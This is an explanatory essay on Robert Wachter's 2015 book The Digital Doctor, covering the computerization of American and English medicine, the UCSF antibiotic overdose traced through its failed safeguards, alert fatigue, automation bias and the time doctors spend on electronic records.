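# Robert Wachter's The Digital Doctor (2015): what it argued about computerized medicine and what held up

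## What is The Digital Doctor, and how was it received?

Robert Wachter's *The Digital Doctor* (2015) is about what happened when American hospitals and doctors' offices moved from paper records to computers within about five years. Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thought the move was necessary and, on balance, good for patients. He also thought the people in charge had misunderstood what kind of change it was, and much of the book is about the problems that resulted.

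Wachter came to computerized medicine through hospital work and knew little about computing. In a 1996 article with Lee Goldman, he coined the word "hospitalist" for a doctor who treats people only while they are in hospital, and by 2015 he ran a division of 60 hospitalists at UCSF. He told the trade magazine Managed Care that he claimed credit for the term but not for the whole field. His other speciality was patient safety, the study of how medical care injures people and how to prevent it.

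The book grew out of that second interest. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Wachter said he had waited 15 years for computers to arrive. Whenever a hospital investigated a serious error, someone would say, "If we just had computers, it would make things better." Once they arrived, he noticed that doctors and nurses talked to each other less, and he saw kinds of mistakes he had not seen before. One of these made him start writing the book. In 2013, his own fully computerized hospital gave a 16-year-old 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic.

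### From paper to screens

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians write notes, order tests and drugs, and read a patient's history. Several people can open it at once from different buildings, and nobody has to decipher handwriting. Yet Wachter writes in *How Information Technology Will Change Everything in Healthcare* that only about 10% of American hospitals and doctors' offices had one in 2008, after vendors had spent decades on their products. He drew the article, written for hospital board members, partly from *The Digital Doctor*.

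Wachter dates the modern push to January 2004, when President George W. Bush made the wiring of healthcare a national goal. Bush then set up a federal office to coordinate the work and gave it $42 million, a small sum for a $3 trillion industry. Its first head, David Brailer, put much of his effort into technical standards, because different record systems need a common language before they can exchange and use data, an ability known as interoperability. Much more money followed the 2008 crash. The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 stimulus law, led to about $30 billion in payments for doctors and hospitals that adopted electronic health records, and by 2015 about 70% of them had.

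Wachter credits the subsidies for the rise from 10% to 70%. The radiologist Saurabh Jha, who is otherwise critical of the programme, agrees in a review also titled *The Digital Doctor* (2015). Nobody tested what would have happened without subsidies, but such a large rise straight after decades of slow change is hard to explain another way.

To earn the payments, a practice or hospital had to use its EHR according to federal rules known as Meaningful Use. Private insurers had earlier given doctors free computers that the doctors did not use, and officials did not want to repeat that with $30 billion. Stage 1, from 2010 to 2012, covered basics such as ordering drugs by computer and keeping a current list of each patient's problems. Stage 2, from 2012, regulated more of the consultation. The computer had to prompt the doctor to hand out educational leaflets, and doctors were accountable for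 whether their patients viewed their records online and sent them to others. By 2015 Wachter wanted the government to cut the programme back to interoperability and little else.

### The argument

Wachter spent about a year on interviews, and the book lists 94 interviewees. They include chief executives of software firms, former federal officials, a family doctor in Dubuque, Iowa, who was struggling with her computer, and a man dying of cancer in Maryland who had become a hero to other patients online. Patricia Salber (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *mHealth* in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*. She found that women made up fewer than 10% of the interviewees, excluding the people involved in the overdose. This was almost her only complaint, and it was a fair one for a book on how technology affects front-line staff, many of them nurses.

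The book has two introductory chapters followed by six parts. "The Note" deals with the medical record and how computers changed conversation at the bedside and between colleagues. "Decisions and Data" is about whether software can diagnose. "The Overdose" goes through the 2013 error one participant at a time, and "The Connected Patient" is about people who read their own records or look for advice from fellow patients. "The Players and the Policies" covers the politics and the companies, and the last part, "Toward a Brighter Future", is a forecast.

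The opening chapter introduces most of the book's argument through the story of Matthew Burton. In August 2003 Burton, a trainee surgeon six weeks into the job in Buffalo, New York, had to respond to four collapsing patients in about an hour with no senior doctor free to help. Three of them died. More experienced trainees were on duty at nearby hospitals, but the records were on paper and could not be sent to them. Burton gave up surgery for medical computing and went to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where he watched nurse practitioners log in to 11 separate systems and click more than 600 times to prepare for the morning round. His team built a summary screen that needed 25 clicks and cut the preparation time from 35 minutes to under five. Wachter expected him to welcome the billions of federal dollars for computerizing medical records, but Burton told him that the government was "mandating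 the use of snake oil".

Paper can be deadly, and so can software that nobody has fitted to the work. Wachter starts by arguing that a computer changes the job and the relationships around it, as well as the speed of the job. Once doctors could see X-rays on any screen, they stopped walking to the radiology department, and the conversations they used to have there ended, though nobody had decided to end them. A nurse who doubted an order would once have tapped the doctor on the shoulder, but now the doctor is typing two floors away.

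If that is right, digitization is what the Harvard psychiatrist Ronald Heifetz calls an adaptive problem. A technical problem can be solved with new tools and a good recipe; Heifetz's example is baking a cake. An adaptive problem can be solved only if the people involved change their behavior, so someone has to persuade them and work through the problem with them. Wachter calls digitizing healthcare "the mother of all adaptive problems".

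Wachter argues that hospitals treated computerization as a technical problem. They bought a system, switched it on, and sometimes blamed clinicians when things went wrong. In his view, the harms followed from that approach, so better choices could undo them. He cites Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told him that other industries had also waited five, ten or fifteen years to benefit from computers, until people reorganized their work around them. Wachter's remedies include user-centred design, in which engineers repeatedly watch real users work with a system and alter it accordingly. He had seen how Boeing spent thousands of hours doing this with pilots in cockpit simulators, and had seen nothing like it in medicine.

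Wachter's argument depends most on the step about hospitals, which is also the least tidy. Many of the problems he describes were technical, such as bad screens and systems that could not exchange data. Engaging the staff does not fix a screen that only the vendor can change, and he concedes that some faults at UCSF were of this kind. He also defends the speed of the federal programme, arguing that stimulus money had to go out fast and that software improves only in use. That defence is hard to reconcile with his case for adaptive work, which is slow and for which the programme's speed left hospitals little time.

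Wachter nonetheless dismisses the idea of returning to paper records in a passage from the book that The Pennsylvania Gazette printed. "Today we are far safer with computers than without them," he said in an interview for UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*. He also told AHRQ PSNet that he would not use a hospital that lacked an EHR.

### Reviews and complaints

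Reviewers mostly liked the book, several of them for its balance. The New York Times review, *'The Digital Doctor' by Robert Wachter Weighs Medicine's Technological Transformation* (2015), praised Wachter's "equipoise" in a field where earlier authors had either mourned the old ways or cheered for the new. The reviewer found his mood "all over the place", sometimes hopeful and sometimes doubtful, and saw that as honest. The government's AHRQ PSNet entry for *The Digital Doctor* (2015) is labeled "Classic", but this endorsement means less than it seems to because Wachter was the site's editor.

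In his Wall Street Journal review, *The Robot Will See You Now* (10 April 2015), the physician Barron Lerner was convinced by Wachter's argument that EHRs turn doctors into data-entry clerks and that blind trust in computers had become a cause of error. But he was "stunned" by the book's closing vision of a hospital run through wall-sized screens, and he doubted that doctors of his generation would ever accept a substitute for being in the room. Matthew Holt, on The Health Care Blog, also criticized the forecast, calling it the most troubling part of the book because it seemed disconnected from all the difficulties Wachter had just described.

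Nicholas Carr, who had written *The Glass Cage*, a critique of automation, said on his blog, Rough Type, that the book's overdose story illustrated almost every problem he wrote about. One was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgement. Carr blamed designers and managers who push skilled people aside in pursuit of efficiency. Wachter would agree with much of that, though he is less critical of the managers.

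Jha criticized the policy, calling HITECH both a success and a disaster. He suggested that if the government had subsidized car purchases in 1896, everyone might have owned a car sooner, but Henry Ford might never have improved on his first model. Jha also disputed that EHRs had made care better, because he saw clinical context disappearing under the mass of data. Yet his answer on whether he would go back to paper was "Truthfully, probably not." Coming from a sceptic, that lends some support to Wachter's central judgement, though a doctor's preference is not a measurement of harm.

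The angriest readers were clinicians, who commented on Wachter's own blog after he invited responses to his post *My Op-Ed in Today's New York Times… and My New Book* (March 2015). One reader congratulated him on a "175 degree turn". A nurse accused him of having promoted these systems and of now selling a book of complaints that others had made for decades: "Where were you 5 and 10 years ago?" Another commenter, Dave Slaughter, quoted him from 2005, without giving a source, on the "breathtaking potential" of computerized records. Slaughter's deeper criticism was of Wachter's remedies. Wachter's newspaper article had admired Boeing for listening to pilots, but it then proposed that doctors learn to focus on patients despite the computer and that academics work more closely with software designers. Slaughter asked what role working doctors and nurses would have, since they were medicine's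 equivalent of the pilots.

In the same thread, Robert Lineberger, who had installed such systems, complained from the other side that Wachter kept glossing over the errors the systems had eliminated.

Slaughter's point about remedies is sound as criticism of the newspaper article but applies less to the book, as he suspected it might. In the piece for hospital boards, Wachter asks for aviation-style field testing as a standard part of healthcare automation and for doctors and nurses to be far more involved.

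The charge that Wachter was late is harder to dismiss. His only reply in the thread was to supply a reference someone had requested. His fuller answers elsewhere amount to a partial admission. He told AHRQ PSNet that he had wanted computers for years and had not anticipated the problems. He added that nobody had yet written about how it feels to be a clinician as medicine goes digital. That is a narrower claim than having discovered the harms, and the nurse's objection does not refute it. He conceded nothing about the value of the technology. Replying to Holt, he wrote that he had "zero doubt" that care was better and safer with the new tools, that HITECH had been right, and that Meaningful Use had since stunted innovation. He also thought doctors were blaming their computers for distress that came partly from wider changes in their profession.

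### The NHS review

In October 2015, six months after the book appeared, the British health secretary Jeremy Hunt asked Wachter to review computing in England's National Health Service (NHS), especially hospital records. In a written statement (Hansard, 2016), Hunt called him an authority on the difficulties of such projects. England's family doctors were almost entirely digital by the mid-2000s, but its hospitals still ran largely on paper. A national programme to change that, launched in 2002, had mostly failed by the time the government closed it in 2011. The official announcement of the review, *Review of information technology in NHS*, still referred to a paper-free service by 2020.

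His advisers, the National Advisory Group on Health Information Technology in England, published their report, *Making IT work*, in September 2016. Much of it repeats the book. Its ten principles include Heifetz's distinction and user-centred design, and the group warned that savings might take ten years or more to appear. But Wachter now took a position on pace that he had not taken on HITECH. The group wrote that it was better to digitize well than quickly. It recommended that the hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) that were ready go first, with help from £4.2 billion that the Treasury had allocated, and that the rest spend several years preparing.

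The group recommended that trusts be able to exchange core data widely by 2020 and that all of them be largely digital by 2023. After that, the subsidies should stop, and regulators should begin to treat any trust that lagged behind as failing on quality and safety. In line with the adaptive argument, the group also recommended a national chief clinical information officer, at least five clinicians with training in informatics at an average-sized trust, and £42 million to build up that workforce.

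NHS England named Keith McNeill to the national post in July 2016, before the group published, according to the Health Foundation. The deadlines slipped, and by the time of Nuffield Trust's *Achieving a digital NHS* (2019), the target year for hospitals had moved to 2024. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* reports that 93% of trusts had an electronic record in 2025, so the 2023 goal was nearly met two years late, if owning a system counts as being largely digital. Only 30% had fully integrated data flows in both directions. The gap is still wide, although this test is stricter than the group's aim for 2020 and almost all providers can at least open a shared record, often through a separate login.

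Training also lagged, with 44% of hospital staff in a 2024 survey saying they had received no further instruction in the system after joining their organization. Digital Health's *Digital NHS faces 'optimism bias' risk after past IT failures* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government said its next big project, a single record for each patient, would probably take several years, based on how earlier NHS programmes had gone.

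## How did a computerized hospital give a boy 39 times his dose, and are its warnings better now?

The error behind Wachter's book happened in July 2013 at UCSF's children's hospital, where a 16-year-old with a genetic immune deficiency, whom the book calls Pablo Garcia, had come for a colonoscopy. For years he had taken one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day to prevent infections, and the doctor who admitted him meant to continue it. But the order was for 38½ tablets, which Wachter usually rounds to 39, and the boy took them that night.

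The staff were used to computers. UCSF had kept electronic records since 2000, according to Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read*, and in 2012 had switched to software from Epic, a large American vendor.

### From one tablet to 38½

Doctors measure Septra by its content of trimethoprim, one of its two ingredients, and for small patients they set the dose by weight. The usual dose is 5 mg per kilogram, which UCSF's *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals* still lists. The boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the computer calculated a dose of about 193 mg. But a double-strength tablet contains 160 mg, or 17% less. UCSF's rules required pharmacists to check with the doctor before rounding a dose by more than 5%, so the pharmacist asked her to re-enter the order as 160 mg.

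She typed 160, but the unit next to it was milligrams per kilogram. Salber writes that the software kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, while EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes a default for children under 40 kg. Either rule would have had the same result here:

160 mg per kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The two 160s cancel out, so the number of tablets equals the boy's weight in kilograms. The doctor had retyped a safe order because of a rule meant to prevent small dosing errors, and retyping it made a much larger error possible.

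The designers could have left the unit box blank and made doctors choose a unit every time. Wachter writes that few systems do this because it would add so many clicks. A reader quoted the passage in *The Overdose* (2015), a MetaFilter discussion of the magazine excerpts from his book.

### Five chances to stop it

The software warned the doctor, but she had a long list of unfinished tasks and other sick children waiting. In Wachter's account, she mistook the warning for another pointless alert, because it looked much like one, and dismissed it. Seegert (2015) reported from one of Wachter's talks, in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy.

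The order then went back to the pharmacist, who also dismissed a warning. In the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter said the pharmacist shared a room the size of a motor home with three colleagues and was getting alerts on about every second drug. The pharmacist had also just asked for 160, and that was the number on his screen.

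In earlier years a technician would have poured the tablets out of a jar, and Wachter thinks she would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on. UCSF instead had a $7 million robot that picked exactly the pills the order specified and sealed them in bar-coded packets. In a passage quoted on Rough Type, the pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot because the machine was so accurate.

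The nurse had doubts. She had been at the hospital for 10 months and was filling in on an unfamiliar floor. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). EyeWorld adds that she had only ever given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a drip, so she had no usual number of tablets to compare with. The boy was not alarmed, since his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

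The nurse also had a bar-code scanner, and she trusted it to check whether the dose was right. Hospitals use these scanners to catch a nurse who picks up the wrong drug or the wrong amount. The scanner compares the packet with the order, so it can't detect a mistake in the order itself. After she scanned the first tablet, the display showed 38 more to give.

The boy had a grand mal seizure, stopped breathing and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but he recovered. UCSF fired nobody. The staff involved, the boy and his mother all agreed to talk to Wachter.

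### Holes in the cheese

Some MetaFilter readers blamed the nurse. One who had worked in hospital pharmacies recalled a strict rule that nurses never give ten times a normal dose without asking. The criticism is fair, since she had the last chance to stop the overdose and had the right instinct, but it does not explain why a doctor and a pharmacist had already let the order through.

Wachter's explanation relies on James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most errors but has holes, and harm follows when the holes in every slice happen to line up. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, Wachter draws the usual lesson that most errors come from competent people trying to do the right thing, so shrinking the holes or adding slices works better than trying to eliminate human error.

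He had expected computers to shrink the holes, and they did shrink some. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) notes from Wachter's account that with paper orders, a drug could take up to 50 steps to reach a patient. Staff could misread or miscopy the order along the way. But a handwritten order for Septra would have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them, with no preset unit for the doctor to overlook.

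The case also shows a weakness in the cheese model, which works best when the slices are independent. Suppose each of five checks misses one bad order in ten. If they fail independently, only one bad order in 100,000 gets past all five. The checks at UCSF were not independent. The robot and the scanner could only reproduce the order, so they could not catch a mistake in it, and the nurse was reassured because a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the dose. AHRQ's *Weighty mistake* describes a similar problem at a clinic where someone entered the wrong weight for a child, which doubled the dose. The child's mother caught the error. The pharmacy had little chance of noticing it because it would probably have received the same wrong weight, so its check added little safety.

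### Ignoring the computer and believing it

The doctor and the pharmacist ignored correct warnings out of alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because most of them are trivial or false. The nurse made the opposite mistake, automation bias, when she trusted a misleading scanner result over her own doubts. All three were following experience, since the alerts were usually worthless and the scanner was almost always right. Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by removing bad warnings. Automation bias is harder to treat, because people have more reason to stop checking as a machine gets more reliable.

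According to the book, UCSF staff received so many alerts that they had to ignore many of them. The hospital handled roughly 350,000 medication orders a month, and pharmacists received alerts on nearly half of them, or more than 5,000 a day. Doctors received 17,000 a month. Wachter later gave a figure of 30,000 to 40,000 for doctors in WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, so the doctors' total is best treated as approximate.

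His figure of 2.5 million monitor alarms a month is much better supported. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in UCSF's five adult intensive care units during March 2013 and counted 2,558,760 from 77 beds (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of a dangerous heart rhythm and found 88.8% false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

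These alarms played no part in the overdose, which began with a different kind of warning on a children's ward, but they show that the noise was partly the hospital's choice. The manufacturer had set the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, to appear as a silent message, and UCSF had made it beep. Patients with constant atrial fibrillation then set it off repeatedly. Drew and colleagues recommended sounding it only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

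### What Wachter took from Boeing

Besides Boeing's testing with pilots, Wachter admired how its engineers limit the number of warnings and rank each one by how quickly the pilot must act. An impending stall sets off red lights, a voice and a shaking control column, while a minor fault produces only a line of text. By that standard, the warning for an order of 39 times the normal dose should look nothing like the warning for an order that is 6% too high.

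He combined this user-centred design with an idea from Toyota, where any worker may stop the assembly line. He argued that hospitals need a similar "stop the line" culture, so that a nurse who doubts an order, like the one at UCSF, can halt it without fear of looking foolish or being punished.

Medical warnings are harder to rank than cockpit warnings, though. In KFF Health News' 2016 article *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders*, Terry Fairbanks, an emergency physician who studies design and error, gave the example of a morphine dose that would be dangerous for most patients but can be normal for someone with advanced cancer. The software therefore has to take the patient's condition into account before it can rank the warning. Hospitals also configure their own systems, so a vendor cannot test one finished product as Boeing does.

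Software that blocked the order outright would probably have prevented this overdose. One reader of Rough Type suggested checking every dose against the most a patient of that size could need. UCSF's software already had such a check, but the doctor could click past it. Making the block absolute would not have required anyone's culture to change, so the case is a weaker example of an adaptive problem than the book suggests.

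Blocking orders can also be dangerous. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), by Brian Strom and colleagues, describes a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of an alert that made it very hard for doctors to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with the same antibiotic that Pablo took. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, against 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. An absolute limit makes sense for a 39-fold overdose, which no patient could need, but few prescribing errors are so clear-cut.

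### Was paper any safer?

One MetaFilter reader suggested that the overdose might be a freak accident, in which several safeguards failed for reasons that might never recur. The reader added that hospitals should weigh it against any good that automation does. One case cannot show how often computers cause or prevent errors, and patients had also died from errors in paper systems.

Wachter cited *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors* (Gordon Schiff and colleagues, 2015), which found that about 6% of the medication errors voluntarily reported from 2003 to 2010 were related to computerized prescribing. He thought 6% was probably too low, because if a doctor ignores one alert after 57 others that day, few people would report the result as a computer error. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet that the study covered about 100,000 errors, but this seems to be a slip, since his New York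 Times article put the number at more than 1 million, according to Electronic Design's *Doctors resist electronic health records*.

Neither view gives a rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how many the computers prevented. The second half of Schiff's study is more informative, because the researchers tried to enter typical dangerous orders from the reports into 13 prescribing systems then in use. Almost 80% of the orders went through, often without any warning, so UCSF's system was not unusual in accepting one.

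Comparisons with paper mostly favour the computer. Eric Poon and colleagues watched nurses at a Boston hospital give about 14,000 doses (*Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, 2010). Not counting doses given early or late, the error rate was 11.5% on units without scanners and 6.8% on units with them. Bar-code scanning therefore prevents many ordinary mistakes, even though it misled the nurse at UCSF.

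Results were more mixed in a British intensive care unit, where Rob Shulman and colleagues (2005) found errors in 6.7% of handwritten prescriptions and 4.8% of computerized ones, but an increase in overdose errors that could have caused serious harm. Their study is one of dozens reviewed in *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*. Other studies in the review also found new kinds of error after the switch, such as duplicate orders. These findings closely match Wachter's claim that computerization reduces mistakes overall but introduces some new and occasionally spectacular ones.

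His view that care is safer with computers is therefore well supported for medication errors, but the evidence on deaths is less clear. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of drug safety, mentions a hospital whose death rate rose after it introduced computerized ordering.

### Warnings since 2015

Doctors still dismiss most alerts. In the KFF Health News article, Shobha Phansalkar of Harvard Medical School said that clinicians ignored between 49% and 96% of them, a range that dates back to a 2006 review. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), by Tahmina Poly and colleagues, found a range of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. The range had not visibly improved, even though most American hospitals had bought new systems in the meantime.

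Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so the override rate alone does not measure danger. But in a study summarized by AHRQ, investigators reviewed every antibiotic prescription that had gone ahead despite an alert and found overdoses, many of which had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to remove some of the useless alerts.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had a similar problem. After it changed systems in 2012, its doctors overrode almost every alert, and one patient had a potentially lethal reaction to a drug because the relevant warning was buried among trivial ones. The hospital caught the mistake in time, and a team of doctors and pharmacists began switching off alerts they judged irrelevant. Eric Shelov, a physician who helped run the hospital's computing, said this had helped but compared it to "trying to turn off the firehose". Helen Haskell,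 a patient advocate, cautioned that alerts had prevented many harmful drug combinations and that doctors should always see some alerts.

The best national evidence comes from a test in which hospitals enter dangerous orders for fictional patients into their own EHRs and record whether a warning appears. In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (2020), David Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals and found that the average score rose from 54% to 66%. Hospitals reached 86% on basic checks, such as those for allergies and excessive doses, but only 46% on harder ones, such as whether a drug suits a patient's kidney function.

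So warnings did get better, at least in the sense that they appeared more often when they should. But UCSF's software would have passed the test on this order, because it warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the 38½ tablets, and the boy still got them. A hospital can also raise its score by adding alerts, which may make its doctors less likely to read any of them. A later study by Classen and colleagues, *Inpatient Electronic Health Record User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (2023), found that hospitals whose clinicians rated their EHR more highly also tended to score better on the test. That fits Wachter's case for user-centred design, although well-run hospitals may simply do well on both.

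Automation bias matters more now that hospitals are adopting AI that gives advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but its doctors had more training in using AI than most doctors get and knew that the software could be wrong.

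Wachter had by then grown more doubtful about relying on a person to make the final check. In a 2024 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, he and his co-authors Julia Adler-Milstein and Donald Redelmeier criticized the common plan of having clinicians review AI output to make it safe. People are bad at watching for rare mistakes in work that is usually right, they argued, so hospitals also need other safeguards. Their argument goes further than "stop the line", which would have helped the nurse at UCSF because she already suspected that something was wrong, while a clinician who has approved hundreds of good AI drafts may not.

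## Did computers draw doctors away from patients, and did they save time or money?

Wachter told GBH in 2016 that when a patient starts to answer a question, the doctor will probably look down at a laptop. He added that many of his colleagues then did two to four more hours of digital work at home, which nobody had expected. His 2015 New York Times article, *Why healthcare tech is still so bad*, opens with a job advertisement from a hospital near Phoenix. The ad promoted new operating rooms and a lovely suburb, but its only bold line was "No E.M.R.", meaning no electronic medical record.

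The book's eighth chapter, available online from O'Reilly as *Unanticipated Consequences*, opens with emergency doctors who spent 44% of their time entering data and clicked up to 4,000 times in a ten-hour shift. Some emergency rooms and practices hired scribes, often students hoping to get into medical school, to do the typing so that the doctor could look at the patient. Wachter pointed out that other industries laid people off after buying computers, while medicine hired more people to enter the data.

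### Colleagues who stopped meeting

Doctors also saw less of each other. Wachter's *Has Technology Ruined the Radiology Profession?* (2015), an edited chapter of the book, is about radiology, the first specialty to go digital. In 2000, 8% of American hospitals stored their X-rays and scans on computers, and by 2008 more than three-quarters did. When the veterans' hospital in Baltimore gave up film in the mid-1990s, in-person consultations about ordinary X-rays fell by 82% without any change in policy. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic told Wachter that he had once deliberately gone a day without speaking to anyone.

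Patients also benefited. When doctors saw a spot on the lung and couldn't find an old film to compare it with, they often ordered a biopsy that turned out to be unnecessary. Now they can usually pull up the old image right away. Wachter gives a figure for the lost visits but not for the avoided biopsies, or for diagnoses that suffered because two doctors never talked, so the net effect on patients is unknown.

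Computers also drew doctors away from nurses on the wards. In a talk described in Penn LDI's *Inadvertently Disconnecting Place-Based Clinical Communications*, Wachter showed a photograph of an empty nurses' station on UCSF's 14th floor and another of a crowded computer room on the 9th, where the trainee doctors had gone to write their notes. Paper charts had kept the trainees near the nurses. Wachter said UCSF had given this "no thought whatsoever" when it went digital.

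Hospitals can repair some of this damage. According to Fierce Healthcare, NYU Langone in New York set up "virtual morning rounds" in which radiologists join the treating doctors by computer and help with decisions about medication. The hospital kept the digital images and gave the doctors a new way to talk to each other, which is roughly what Wachter means by adaptive work.

### The swollen note

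Doctors used to write notes to tell colleagues, or remind themselves, what was wrong with the patient and what to do next. Wachter compares the electronic note to a Christmas tree sagging under its ornaments, because doctors must also use it to justify the bill, supply data for quality measures and record that treatments happened. Copying has made notes longer still, since a doctor can paste in the previous day's note, including any mistakes, in a second.

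Wachter worried less about copying than about how trainees thought. In a Society of Hospital Medicine blog post, *Putting the “A” Back in SOAP Notes*, he complained that they now treated a patient as a series of separate problems and never described the patient's overall condition. He blamed limits on their working hours as well as the software.

Copying has become more common since the book. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues' *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) analysed more than 100 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half the words repeated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33% in notes written in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Healthcare IT Today's *What Duplicate Patient Notes Reveal About Health Care and Its Records* (2022) argues that patients who ask for their records suffer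 most from this duplication.

### How much time?

Christine Sinsky, the Dubuque doctor whom Wachter had watched struggle with her computer in 2014, later led the study that most people now cite. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), observers followed 57 doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and desk work. Even in the examination room, they spent 37% of their time on the computer and paperwork. Those who kept diaries reported working one or two more hours each night, so Wachter's figure of two to four hours was somewhat high.

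Paper records also took time, but this study had no group using paper. The nearest comparison is *Time Spent in Face-to-Face Patient Care and Work Outside the Examination Room* (2005), in which Andrew Gottschalk and Susan Flocke observed a small group of family doctors in Ohio and found that they spent about 55% of the day with patients. The two teams studied different kinds of doctor and classified the work differently, so I would not put much weight on the size of the gap between 55% and 27%.

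Researchers no longer need observers, because the software logs what its users do. In *More Tethered to the EHR* (2024), Brian Arndt and colleagues used these logs to follow primary care doctors at the University of Wisconsin. Between 2019 and 2023, the doctors' time in the EHR rose by 28 minutes, or 8%, for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and their time on the inbox rose by 24%. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (2024), by A Jay Holmgren and colleagues, found that doctors in a national sample spent 5.8 hours in the EHR for every eight hours of appointments.

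So a decade of practice and upgrades had not given doctors their time back, partly because they had a new kind of work. Writing for Microsoft (2023), Wachter described doctors answering, after hours and without pay, a "tsunami" of messages from patients who could now read their notes and test results online. This messaging burdens doctors but also gives many patients better access to them.

### Software or billing?

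Matthew Burton's project at the Mayo Clinic comes close to isolating the software's effect. The nurse practitioners' morning routine had taken 600 clicks and more than 200 changes of screen. His summary screen cut the clicks to 25 and saved them about half an hour each morning. In Wachter's opening chapter, Burton recalls nurse practitioners who were so busy hunting for data that they missed a large drop in a patient's blood count, and he says they made fewer mistakes with the new screen. This evidence covers only a few people on one surgical service, and it comes from Burton, whose team built the screen. But the patients and the billing rules had not changed, so bad design accounted for most of those 30 minutes.

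Burton also explained why nobody had fixed it sooner. Clinical software is inseparable from billing software, and vendors sell to chief executives, so billing often takes priority. A blog post from NEJM (2019), for example, describes a "Cardiology Coder" who reviewed a trainee's notes to check that his list of symptoms used the right words.

Doctors outside the United States have an easier time with the same software, as we would expect if American billing is to blame. In *Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (2021), Holmgren and colleagues compared clinicians who all used Epic's software. The Americans spent 90 minutes a day actively using it, against 59 minutes for the others, and received more than twice as many messages. Craig Joseph, a physician at a consultancy, writes in *Note bloat, we can’t quit you* that American notes are up to four times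 as long as those in countries with comparable economies.

In January 2021, Medicare and the American Medical Association stopped tying payment for office visits to how much history and examination the doctor wrote down. Nate Apathy and colleagues found in *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (2022) that doctors billed differently in the following months, but the length of their notes and the time they spent on them barely changed. Billing rules probably helped make notes long in the first place, but templates, habit and fear of lawsuits may have kept them long after the rules changed.

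In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout Among US Physicians* (2020), Edward Melnick and colleagues found that doctors who rated their EHR as harder to use were more likely to be burned out. The average rating was 46 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which is an F. But exhausted people may rate everything lower. National surveys by Tait Shanafelt and colleagues found burnout in 54% of doctors in 2014, 38% in 2020, 63% in 2021 and 45% in 2023. The software didn't change enough to explain those swings, and the pandemic explains the largest. The EHR is better described as a steady source of strain than as the cause of the trend.

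### The productivity paradox

In 2005 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, predicted that computers would save $81 billion a year by improving efficiency and safety (quoted in Terry, 2014, *Pit Crews with Computers*). Those savings did not appear. Wachter explains this in chapter 26 by the productivity paradox, the observation that productivity can go years without measurably rising despite heavy spending on computers.

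The chapter begins with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson's *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993) gives four possible reasons. The statistics may miss the benefits because they measure quality and convenience poorly. For example, a biopsy that a patient no longer needs looks like lost output. The benefits may come late because people need years to learn. Some firms may gain only at the expense of others, leaving no overall gain. Or managers may have bought computers they should not have.

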